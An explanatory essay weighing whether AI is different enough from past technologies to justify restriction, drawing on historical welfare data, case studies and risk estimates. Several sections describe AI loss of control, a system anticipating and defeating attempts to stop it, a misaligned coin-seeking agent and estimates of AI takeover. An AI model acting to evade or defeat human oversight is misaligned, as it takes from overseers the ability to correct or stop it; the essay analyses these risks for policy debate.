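# Is AI Different Enough from Past Technologies to Justify Restricting It?

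## The two arguments and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people ordinarily do by thinking, such as writing, programming or diagnosing an illness. The most capable current systems are general-purpose, meaning one system can do many unrelated tasks. Their developers train them on very large amounts of data instead of writing their rules line by line. Some of these developers say they aim to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field.

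Governments disagree about how far to restrict AI. A restriction is any rule or agreement, from a licence to a ban, that limits who may build, train, release or use AI. Much of the public dispute is about how AI compares with past technologies. Opponents of restriction point out that steam power, electricity, cars and the internet each caused alarm at the time, and that most people who lived through them ended up better off. Those who want AI restricted answer that advanced AI could escape human control, which no earlier machine could do in the same sense. An MP named Hardy asked two witnesses at a Canadian House of Commons committee (2025) "what is so different now" after a hundred years of new technology.

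### The track-record argument

The case for leaving AI to develop as earlier technologies did runs as follows.

1. Past technologies made most lives longer and richer, although people misused every major one.
2. AI is like those technologies in the respects that produced the improvement.
3. So AI will probably improve lives on balance too.
4. So restricting AI would forgo large benefits.

The economist Michael Strain gave a short version of the argument in Project Syndicate in 2023. He pointed to child mortality, which fell from 43% in 1800 to 4% in 2017, and concluded that AI, "like all general-purpose technologies before it, will improve human welfare". A general-purpose technology is one that many industries adopt and build on, such as electricity.

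The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that AI is like earlier technologies. Many of the similarities have no effect on the outcome, so the claim needs to be backed by an explanation of why things went well before. Strain offers two mechanisms. New technologies destroy jobs but also create ones that nobody foresaw, and when a technology causes a problem, people can make money by selling a remedy, as firms now do with tools that authenticate videos. Both mechanisms are plausible, but they need time and a society that still functions.

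The last step does not automatically follow, because a technology can be good on balance and still have parts that people are better off without. When governments took the lead out of petrol, for example, drivers kept their cars. Restricting AI forgoes large benefits only if the restriction applies to the uses that bring them. Even then, the harm it prevents might outweigh the loss.

### The reply

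The opposing argument has the same form.

1. Past technologies turned out well because people kept control of them and could correct their mistakes.
2. Advanced AI may remove both conditions.
3. So the record of past technologies does not cover advanced AI.

The argument's standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that destroys humanity in the course of making as many paperclips as possible. But the argument only removes one reason for confidence. It does not predict a disaster, and anyone who thinks one is likely has to argue for that separately.

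Some opponents accept the logic. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, a 2025 commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, grants that if AI really were a technology like none before, the good outcomes of the last two centuries would be "much less reassuring". But ITIF denies that it is, because AI's core ideas go back to the 1930s and 1940s and the recent leap came from more data, faster processors and cheap cloud computing. That history is fair, but it doesn't settle much, since gradual development can still produce something new. ITIF also observes that almost every complex field still needs human oversight. This bears more directly on control, but it describes present systems, and the reply concerns later ones.

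The reply is also weak where it claims that the record is good because people kept control. The record could also be good because earlier machines were too weak or too specialised to do irreparable harm, whoever controlled them, and luck may have played a part.

There is some evidence that experts divide at these points. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into separate premises, then paired optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, they found 7,526 pairs of arguments with incompatible conclusions. Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the underlying disagreements and forecasts 26%, both well above their share of the premises. Present facts accounted for 19%, about half their share of the premises, and values for 11%. In one pair that could represent the whole dispute,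 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that an existential risk allows no second chance. The guests of a single podcast are an unusual sample of experts, and language models did the sorting, although human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked.

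### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse is harm done by people who use a working technology for harmful ends, as when a fraudster clones a voice. An accident is unintended harm from a technology that fails or that someone operates badly. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, redirect or stop an AI system or a group of them.

Misuse, accident and loss of control overlap. Misuse and accident describe how a harm begins, while loss of control describes what people can still do about it afterwards, so either misuse or an accident can lead to loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows for people deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the science with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international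 organisations, sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability, but also allows that somebody might instruct a system to undermine human control.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but it can also occur without loss of control, as it did here.

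Loss of control does not require misalignment either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) allows that people could lose control of a system that is merely unpredictable and has few if any goals. The paper also discusses the distinction between active loss of control, where a system's own behaviour defeats oversight, and passive loss of control, where people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or because their competitors have already done so. Passive loss of control has some precedent. No modern city could switch off its electricity for a month, although its engineers can still repair the grid and change how it runs.

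### Five hard cases

Two questions do more work than the labels: who or what is causing the harm, and can anyone stop it?

A driver who skids on a wet road has lost control in the everyday sense, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) also uses the phrase for road crashes. But the car has no aim of its own, and within seconds either the driver regains control or the car loses momentum and stops. The skid is an accident, whereas deliberately steering a working car into a crowd would be misuse.

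Nuclear weapons are harder to classify. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, but people chose the target and gave the order, and the missile does nothing beyond that. A nuclear war would be misuse, or an accident if it followed a false alarm. Nuclear weapons show that a technology can threaten irreparable harm without escaping human control, so the track-record argument has a problem even if AI stays obedient. They are also a problem for the reply, which groups control with the ability to correct mistakes, because people can control a weapon and still be unable to undo its use.

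In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It spread much faster than he had planned and severely slowed thousands of machines. Although Morris had lost control of the worm, the wider community could still stop it. Within days administrators had disconnected machines and closed the security holes it used, and it had no means of finding new ones.

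Invasive species are the closest precedent for losing control of AI. In 1935, scientists working for the Queensland sugar industry released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging the crop. The toads bred, spread across northern Australia and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them. Nobody intends or directs this harm, and nobody has found a way to remove the toads from the continent. History therefore does contain a lasting loss of control, although over an animal and not a machine. But toads lack the foresight to work out what a trapping programme is for and plan around it.

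Automated markets add the problem of many programs interacting. On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, trading programs sold into a falling market and drove American share prices down steeply within minutes. Each program was doing more or less what its owner wanted, but their reactions to one another caused harm. A five-second halt on a Chicago futures exchange helped stop the fall, and prices soon regained most of the loss. Chin and colleagues mention a comic example in which two booksellers' repricing systems on Amazon drove the price of one book above $23 million. In both cases people could intervene, and the programs had no way to stop them.

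The reply depends on the possibility that AI will anticipate attempts to stop it and act to defeat them. The five cases include no precedent for this, although they do for speed, self-copying and irreversibility.

### Two definitions of losing control

Researchers have not agreed on what "loss of control" covers. A practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events from public information, called the concept "poorly defined to date". On a loose reading, it already includes a chatbot getting around one of its own guardrails.

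Bengio and colleagues define loss of control narrowly: at least one general-purpose AI system must be running "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible. Their executive summary uses the vaguer phrase "no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sensibly bases its incident-response scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control in this sense.

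Chin and colleagues begin further back, with what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. (Nobody controls the sunrise, however dependable it is.) By their account, anyone in control needs four things:

- the ability to keep setting and revising goals;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
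- enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the plan;
- subordinate people and systems whose own goals fit the larger one.

When any of these fails, some control is lost. How much that matters depends on who has lost control, and at what level. If a driver steals a delivery truck, the company loses control of that load to the driver, but it can still achieve its larger aim by sending replacement goods in another truck. On this view, people can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence.

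The reply depends on which definition it uses. On the broad one, the premise that people kept control of past technologies is false. People repeatedly lost control of trucks, ships and spacecraft, and Chin and colleagues say that loss of control, as they define it, has existed for a long time. On the narrow one, the premise is true only by definition, because the wording covers only general-purpose AI systems and no earlier technology could meet it. The reply needs a premise between these two. With earlier machines, however badly things went for the driver or crew, someone could still correct, redirect or stop the technology, but advanced AI might take that ability away from everyone at once. People can test this claim against history and real systems.

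### Whether AI is different, and whether to restrict it

Answering one of these questions does not settle the other, though people often argue as if it did. All four combinations of answers are coherent.

ITIF argues that AI is not different from past technologies and that governments should not restrict it, or at least not stringently, because "evolving rules, practices, and system refinements" will reduce its risks, as they did with earlier technologies. Strain agrees that AI resembles past technologies but says it "should be appropriately regulated", provided that regulation does not stifle it. Someone could also think AI is ordinary and want stricter rules than Strain does. Governments already license pilots and require drug trials, and people can support those rules without believing that aircraft or medicines are unprecedented.

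Malo Bourgon holds that AI is different and that governments should restrict it. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and was one of the two witnesses who answered Hardy. In the reply printed by openparliament.ca, he conceded that many past warnings about technology had been wrong, but said that those about nuclear weapons had not. He said a system that could automate the process of automation was "different in kind". Yet he asked the committee to stop only the race to AI that exceeds humans in every way, and said many of today's systems and applications should be regulated like normal new technologies. Because his answer depends on the system, anyone who asks whether "AI" is different should first say which AI they mean.

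Fewer people openly defend the remaining combination, that AI is different and governments should still not restrict it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes close to it in a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, in which he counts the lives that would be lost because of delay. Others might reach this position because they doubt that any restriction would work. Antoine Guilmain, a technology lawyer and the other witness at the Canadian House of Commons, raised a similar doubt without taking a side on whether AI is different. He said that superintelligence concerned him and that he could not define it, and he questioned whether legislators should put a moratorium on something they cannot define. He would have them start by looking for gaps in the laws that already apply to AI.

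## What technology has done for quality of life

Impressive figures support the first premise of the track-record argument, that past technologies made most lives longer and richer. But these figures measure only how people lived, so by themselves they can't separate the effect of technology from those of income, government or peace.

### The long series

Child mortality has the longest data series. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) combines estimates from burial sites, old population records and studies of hunter-gatherers, and reports that on average about half of all children died before the age of 15. In Sweden, which set up the first national statistical office in 1749, the share was 40%. Estimates this old are uncertain, but slow population growth supports them. Couples had many more than four children on average, yet populations barely grew, so a large share of children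 must have died before having any of their own. By 1950 the worldwide share had fallen to one in four, and it is now about 4%.

Official child mortality statistics usually cover only deaths before the age of five. In 2024 the global rate was 37.4 deaths per 1,000 live births, and 4.9 million children died, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Child mortality (under 5 years)* (2026). The rate in sub-Saharan Africa was nearly 14 times the rate in Europe and Northern America. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) reports that the global rate has fallen 60% since 1990, but the decline has slowed from 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015 to 1.5% a year since. WHO and UNICEF use the same UN estimates, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The estimators also revise the series with each round, so WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026)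 warns against comparing one year's report with the last.

Global life expectancy rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023 and more than doubled in every region, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2025). Life expectancy is the age an average newborn would reach if a given year's death rates never changed. Adults gained years as well as children. Major reversals included China's Great Leap Forward famine, the HIV/AIDS epidemic in sub-Saharan Africa and, most recently, the COVID-19 pandemic. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 22.1 million more deaths than expected between 2020 and 2023, and puts 2023 life expectancy slightly below its 2019 level. The separate Global Burden of Disease study puts it back at its 2019 level, as Daily Sabah reported in *Global life expectancy returns to pre-Covid levels, new research shows*.

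Around 60% of people lived in extreme poverty in 1950, compared with roughly 10% today, according to Mahler's World Bank blog post *Extreme poverty*. The World Bank's *Poverty* page puts the number of people at about 2.3 billion in 1990 and 811 million in 2026. These figures use a new poverty line, which the World Bank (2025) raised in June 2025 from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, after adjusting for differences in prices between countries. The line is the median of low-income countries' own poverty lines, and most of the increase came from changes in those national lines. Together with new survey data, the change raised the estimate for 2022 from 713 million to 838 million people, although nobody had become poorer. Comparing old figures with new ones can therefore show a false increase, but the long decline looks much the same under either line. The decline did stall recently, however. The World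 Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds the rate unchanged since 2019, and calculates that 243 million fewer people would be poor today if the pace of 2000–13 had continued.

Hunger is harder to track over centuries. UNICEF (2026) and four other UN agencies estimate that 645 million people, 7.8% of the world's population, went hungry in 2025, down from 8.6% in 2022, and that 2.69 billion could not afford a healthy diet. Famine records go back further. About 130 million people died in famines between 1870 and 1970, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, and far fewer have died since, although famines are about as frequent as before.

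The price of artificial light is the most extreme case. The economist William Nordhaus calculated that in 1800 people had to work about five hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light from tallow candles, roughly what one bright household bulb now gives in an hour. In 1992 it took less than a second of work. Conventional price indexes missed most of this change because they tracked the prices of candles, gas and electricity rather than the price of the light itself. Nordhaus (1994) calculated in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* that such an index overstates the growth in light's price since the early nineteenth century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. If statisticians have made similar mistakes with other goods, people have become richer than official figures suggest. But light is about the most favourable example he could have picked, and nothing similar has happened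 to the price of a haircut or a house.

### How much of this was technology

In 1975, the demographer Samuel Preston compared life expectancy and national income across countries in the 1930s and the 1960s. He found that at any given level of income, people lived longer in the 1960s, and he attributed only 10% to 25% of the gain in life expectancy to growth in income. The rest includes the effects of technology, but also those of public health administration, foreign aid and the spread of simple knowledge, such as why people should wash their hands.

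Vaccines are the clearest example of a technology that has improved quality of life. Shattock and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that vaccination had saved 154 million lives since 1974, when WHO began its global immunisation programme. Of those saved, 146 million were children under five, and measles vaccine alone accounted for about 94 million of the total. The study attributed 40% of the worldwide fall in infant mortality over the period to vaccination. These estimates come from models that compare the actual world with one in which nobody received the vaccines, so they depend on assumptions about how many people diseases like measles would have killed as nutrition and medical care improved. Even a much lower number would still be very large. Measles vaccine had existed since 1963, but children in poor countries continued to die of measles for years because nobody had brought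 them the vaccine.

Economists disagree much more about clean water. In 2005 David Cutler and Grant Miller studied 13 American cities that began filtering and chlorinating their water at different times in the early twentieth century. Comparing death rates before and after, they credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in total mortality and about three quarters of the fall in infant mortality. In a 2022 paper, Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees reexamined the question using 25 cities and a slightly longer period. They attributed part of the earlier result to transcription errors in the data, and concluded that neither water treatment nor the other measures they studied, such as sewage treatment and rules on milk, contributed substantially to the fall in total or infant mortality. They still found that filtration reduced deaths from typhoid. The later paper has more cities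 and more accurate data, so the earlier estimate now looks too high. Economists still don't agree on what caused the large fall in mortality, even though the United States is one of the best-documented countries in the world.

The fall in poverty depended even more on institutions. The World Bank credits it largely to economic growth in East and South Asia. China's growth accelerated after the government began to loosen its control of farming and trade in 1978. For a long time, Chinese firms and farmers mainly used machines and methods that richer countries already had. That technology made the growth possible, but policy strongly influenced when it happened.

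The same is true of many of the child deaths that remain. According to WHO, most are preventable with cheap measures that already exist. UNICEF reports that countries the World Bank classes as fragile or affected by conflict have a quarter of the world's births and half of its deaths of children under five. Children there mostly need a working health service rather than a new invention.

### Haber-Bosch

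Few technologies show benefit and misuse as closely joined as the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia out of air. Plants need nitrogen to build proteins. Nitrogen makes up 78% of the air, but its atoms cling together in pairs that most plants cannot break apart. Farmers used to get it from manure, from crops such as beans whose root bacteria can capture it, and from deposits of nitrate in Chile. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber combined nitrogen with hydrogen to produce ammonia:

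N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

High pressure pushes the reaction towards ammonia, and a catalyst lets it run fast enough to be useful. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, worked out how to run the reaction on an industrial scale, and BASF opened the first plant at Oppau in 1913.

Factories can turn ammonia into fertiliser or into nitric acid, which is used to make TNT and most other military explosives. When the First World War began, the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, and without synthetic ammonia Germany would probably have run out of explosives well before 1918. By the Second World War, every major power was making synthetic ammonia.

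*How a Century of Ammonia Synthesis Changed the World* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimates that fertiliser made from synthetic ammonia fed 48% of the world's population, and links explosives made from synthetic nitrogen compounds to 100 to 150 million deaths in the wars of the twentieth century. Neither figure measures the difference ammonia synthesis made. Without it, people would have ploughed more land, eaten less meat and wasted less food, so fewer than 48% would have gone unfed. As for the deaths, armies had already been using explosives made from mined nitrate for decades, and many of the war dead starved or died of disease. Even so, it is hard to find assumptions under which the process did more harm than good, because billions of people depend on it and the wars had other causes.

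Products made from ammonia have also caused deadly accidents. In 1921 a store of fertiliser at Oppau exploded and killed more than 500 people, and in 2020 a neglected stock of ammonium nitrate in the port of Beirut killed more than 200. Ordinary use of fertiliser does damage too, because crops take up only about half of the nitrogen that farmers apply. Much of the rest washes into rivers and coastal waters, where it feeds algae that use up the oxygen, and some becomes nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas.

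### War, lead and smoke

The two world wars killed about 80 million people. Railways, machine guns, aircraft and factories allowed governments to kill so many people so quickly, and the Nazi government used railways and gas chambers to murder Jews from across Europe. Mass death did not require industrial technology, since the Taiping Rebellion in China killed at least 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s with far less industry. Global life expectancy roughly doubled over the twentieth century despite the wars, which is a good reason to think the average gain is real, although the people who were killed did not share in it.

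Leaded petrol is different because there is little to say in its favour. In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. (He later developed CFC refrigerants, which governments phased out after scientists found that they damaged the ozone layer.) Lead was a known poison, and in 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the compound. Oil companies sold leaded petrol for decades anyway, although there were other ways to prevent knocking, such as adding alcohol. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that lead from petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 points each on average. The total is uncertain because they combined blood tests with studies of how childhood lead exposure affects intelligence, but even a much smaller loss would outweigh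 the benefits of leaded petrol.

Air pollution is a still larger harm, but modern technology causes only part of it. The Health Effects Institute, an American research body, attributed 8.1 million deaths in 2021 to air pollution. Cars, factories and coal-fired power stations caused some of these deaths, but about 3 million came from the smoke of wood, dung and coal that people burn at home, often because they lack modern technology such as a gas or electricity supply.

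### What industrial workers gained, and when

The long-run gains in income began with the Industrial Revolution in late eighteenth-century Britain. That revolution is also the best-documented case of a transformation that did little for many of the people who lived through it.

Technology's effect on workers depended on which task a machine took over. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) retells the story of the hand-loom weavers that Friedrich Engels described in the 1840s. After the spinning jenny made yarn cheap in the 1760s, demand for cloth and weavers' wages rose. Then manufacturers mechanised weaving too, and hand-loom weavers had to compete with machines. In Manchester, Engels found them working 18-hour days for almost nothing. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the loss of work to machines the displacement effect, and the creation of new work for people the reinstatement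 effect. In Kishtainy's account, displacement dominated in the early decades, and reinstatement grew stronger in the second half of the nineteenth century, as industry began to need engineers, machine technicians and telephone operators.

The economic historian Robert Allen named the early decades of industrialization in Britain "Engels' pause". He calculated in 2009 that output per British worker rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840, while the rate of profit doubled and real wages stagnated. The period was long enough to cover most of a weaver's working life, from age 15 to 55. Allen argues that the new machines raised the demand for capital, so its owners took most of the gain. They reinvested much of it, and after mid-century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output.

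Nicholas Crafts disputed this in 2022. He argued that employers did not take a growing share of national income, since labour's share hardly changed, and that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did too. Under either explanation of the pause, the weaver's wages bought hardly more food and rent. Nordhaus's correction would not change that much, because poor households spent very little on light.

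Wages also don't measure the harm industrial towns did to people's health. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy in Britain's large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, when the national figure was around 40. By their estimate, life expectancy in these cities did not clearly pass its 1820s level until the 1870s. Overcrowding and sewage in the drinking water caused most of the harm. People kept moving to these cities because wages were higher than on the farms, so many presumably thought the extra pay was worth the risk to their health, though their children had no say in the decision.

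Adult height reflects how well people ate as children and how often they were ill. Army records analysed by Roderick Floud and colleagues suggest that British men born around 1850 were shorter than men born in the 1820s. This evidence is weaker than the mortality figures because the army took volunteers. Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017) point out that taller and healthier men may have stopped enlisting as civilian wages improved, which would have made soldiers shorter on average even if the population had not become shorter.

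### Do large transitions hurt people first?

Some critics of technological optimism argue from this history that the largest transitions harmed most of the people they immediately affected, sometimes for many generations, and that the benefits came to their descendants. Farming led to crowding, infectious disease, worse diets and rule by kings. Writing served tax collectors and palace officials long before ordinary people read anything. Iron made better ploughs but also better weapons, and industry brought the slums of Manchester. The critics make an exception for vaccines, sanitation and goods such as refrigerators and bicycles, which helped people more or less from the start. Their explanation is that a technology that directly meets a need tends to be good straight away, while one that changes how people produce and organise tends first to strengthen whoever already has power.

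The explanation is plausible, and the critics are right that a long-run upward trend can hide a century of misery. Farming is their strongest example. Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the skeletons of early European farmers with the heights their DNA predicted, and found them about 4 centimetres shorter than expected relative to people before farming, a sign of poor diet or frequent illness. But the claim that farming also greatly shortened lives is harder to support. In the studies that Our World in Data draws on, 49% of hunter-gatherer children died before puberty, almost exactly the share in later farming societies. Most of those hunter-gatherers lived in modern times, often on poor land, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that children's survival more likely stagnated than declined over ten thousand years.

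The argument also rests on about five transitions, chosen by people who already had the thesis in mind, and such a sample cannot establish a rule. The electrical age fits the proposed rule badly. Between 1900 and 1950, while Americans were wiring their homes, buying cars and installing telephones, their life expectancy rose from about 47 to 68 years. Some of what critics blame on industry is also much older. Death rates in cities had been high since ancient Rome, and children had always worked on farms.

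The best reply is that Manchester was as bad as the critics say, but that weak institutions made it so. In 1830 most British workers could not vote, towns had no duty to provide drains, and inspectors did not visit factories. A country that has elections, regulators and a health service can deal with a new technology much sooner. Oil has ruined the politics of some countries, but Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil, saved the money. This is a good reason to expect later transitions to go better than the first industrial one. But anyone who argues this way can no longer claim that technology turns out well if people leave it alone.

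### Safety rules, unions and public health law

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that higher productivity does not automatically make most people better off, and that institutions help determine who gains. Employers share the gains when new technology creates a need for workers, and when workers have enough power to demand a share. Where neither condition holds, inventions can enrich a few people or make conditions worse. In medieval Europe, lords and the Church took much of the extra output from better mills and ploughs. In the American South, the cotton gin, invented in 1793 to separate cotton fibre from seed, made cotton profitable over a vast new area, and planters responded by expanding slavery. The number of enslaved people rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. In Britain, they argue, ordinary people began to benefit widely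 only after railways and other industries created new kinds of jobs, and after workers won votes, unions and factory laws.

For wages, I would not give the institutions too much of the credit, and the dates are the main reason.

Real wages were rising from the middle of the nineteenth century, but even in the early 1890s only around one British worker in ten belonged to a union. Allen attributes the rise to capital eventually catching up with the new machines, an explanation that doesn't depend on unions. Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that the Factory Acts only hastened a decline in child labour that better machinery and rising family incomes were already causing. Unions and labour laws probably did more in the twentieth century, when they protected far more workers.

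The case is stronger for health and safety. A family in Manchester could not protect itself from cholera by working harder, because a sewer is useful only if the whole street connects to it. Towns needed powers to tax, borrow and dig. Parliament granted those powers, and later imposed duties, in a series of laws that culminated in the Public Health Act of 1875. Life expectancy in the large cities rose over the same decades. The doubts about American water filters are a reason not to credit any single measure with the whole improvement, but it is difficult to see how private buyers would have built the sewers.

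The benefits of car safety equipment can be estimated more exactly. Charles Kahane, of the American road safety regulator, calculated in 2015 that equipment such as seat belts, airbags and better brakes had saved about 613,000 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, with seat belts responsible for more than half. Engineers invented the belt, regulators made manufacturers fit it, and state laws got many drivers to wear it, so it is hard to divide the credit between technology and regulation. Public health measures also depended on technology, since Victorian towns needed steam pumps for their sewers and a growing economy to pay for them.

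The first premise of the track-record argument is true, by a wide margin, of the average person over a century or more. It is not true of every technology, as leaded petrol shows, or of every generation, as the weavers' experience shows. People had also usually intervened heavily before they enjoyed the gains, by putting filters on the technology, inspecting it, taxing it or forcing its owners to share the proceeds.

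## How far the record can be projected

The track-record argument is an induction. Past technologies improved most lives, so the next one probably will too. People often reason this way, usually with good results. An insurer, for example, estimates what a young driver will cost from the accidents of earlier young drivers, without knowing this driver's character. The method works when much the same process produces the new case and the old ones, and the main dispute is whether that is true of AI.

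### Choosing what to compare AI with

A reference class is the set of past cases on which a forecaster bases an estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a spectrum of how well such classes work. For a coin toss, past experience is a highly reliable guide. For a driver's accident risk, two reasonable sets of data might give estimates 20% apart, which an insurer can tolerate. Geopolitical events are harder to forecast. No country had left the euro before 2015, so a forecaster asked whether Greece would leave could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency.

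AI can be placed in several categories, and their records differ. It is an invention, and inventions have mostly been good for people. It can also be a weapon, and few people would defend nerve gas by citing the benefits of other inventions. If a future AI could plan better than people can, its arrival would also resemble that of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for the species already there.

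Some advocates of pausing AI say that the word "technology" leads people into a bucket error, which means grouping different things together and then reasoning about them as if they were one thing. Ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses are all technology. They all apply knowledge, but that doesn't indicate whether the next technology will do good. A defender of the broad class can answer that narrower classes contain few cases, and that nobody knows which of them a machine that doesn't exist yet will belong to. But extra cases only make an estimate steadier, not more relevant to a different kind of case, just as an insurer can learn little about a racing driver from the records of a million commuters.

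Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, shows how much an estimate of AI risk depends on which past events are counted. Someone could count a hundred major inventions since farming began, none of which wiped out humanity, and put the risk at about 0%. Someone else could count a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, and put it at about 100%. The second count is shaky, since fossils from Kenya suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same region for hundreds of thousands of years. Alexander uses the two counts only to show that a base rate is worth little until someone explains why it is the right one.

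Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, counts more carefully, using several reference classes to estimate the risk that AI more capable than people would cause human extinction within fifty years. Three of them give the following estimates.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
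| Inventions that looked threatening | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% |
| Species that a newly capable species drove extinct | 0 | 67% | 6.69% |

Inventions and species, which Alexander put at opposite extremes, are fairly close together here. Their order reverses under the geometric mean, which gives 2.8% for inventions and 0.5% for species. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and his results range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 depending on how he combines the classes. He also estimates that such an AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of humanity's resources. These figures are higher partly because they draw on other comparisons, such as the share of resources that governments and companies control, for which his weighted average is 20%. They are also more relevant to the reply to the track-record argument, because that reply is about control.

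### What a clean record can rule out

The invention class is the one that the track-record argument needs, and its arithmetic is simple. Suppose there have been 100 major technologies, and let *p* be the chance that any one of them ends humanity. If the chances are equal and independent, the probability of surviving all 100 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. To find a 95% upper bound on *p*, statisticians look for the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

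(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3%

The shortcut for this is the rule of three: after *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a bound. It adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record, which makes the estimate 1/102, or about 1%. Freitas-Groff adds half of each, which would give 0.5%. The two estimates differ only because of the imaginary cases, since the real ones include no failures. The estimate also depends on how many cases are counted. Freitas-Groff's formula gives his lowest figure for inventions when the count is 81, and his highest when it is about seven.

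The record rules out a high typical risk. If each of 100 major technologies had carried a 10% chance of ending humanity, the odds of surviving them all would have been about 1 in 38,000. The record doesn't rule out a typical risk of 1%, because people would survive 100 such technologies 37% of the time. At that level of risk, there would be a 63% chance of a fatal one among the next 100. Elsewhere in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander agrees that technology has been a great bet, but says that nobody should stake everything on a bet, however good.

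Even the 3% figure is too favorable to the track-record argument. It counts every trial as finished, although nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years and people could still use them. It also assumes that every technology carries the same risk. If they don't, the bound applies to the average risk, and ninety-nine harmless inventions are weak evidence about one that differs in whatever made them harmless.

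### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and he attributes this to luck, since people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

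His main example is an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Nobody knew this when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In the imaginary history, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, and extortionists, nihilists or the merely curious would have destroyed many cities. People were spared this because the physics happened to make bombs hard to build, not because of wise policy.

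Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as at least 15% of the world's population dying, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade. The conditions that would have to change are weak policing, weak global governance and a population that includes a few people willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

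On Bostrom's own definition, a technology's danger depends partly on the society that develops it, so the urn is misleading in suggesting that a ball has its colour before anyone draws it. A country with good vaccines could survive a pathogen that would have ruined an earlier society, so beneficial technologies (white balls) can make later ones less dangerous. The claim that people have avoided a black ball by luck also goes too far, because they needed no luck if the urn contains none.

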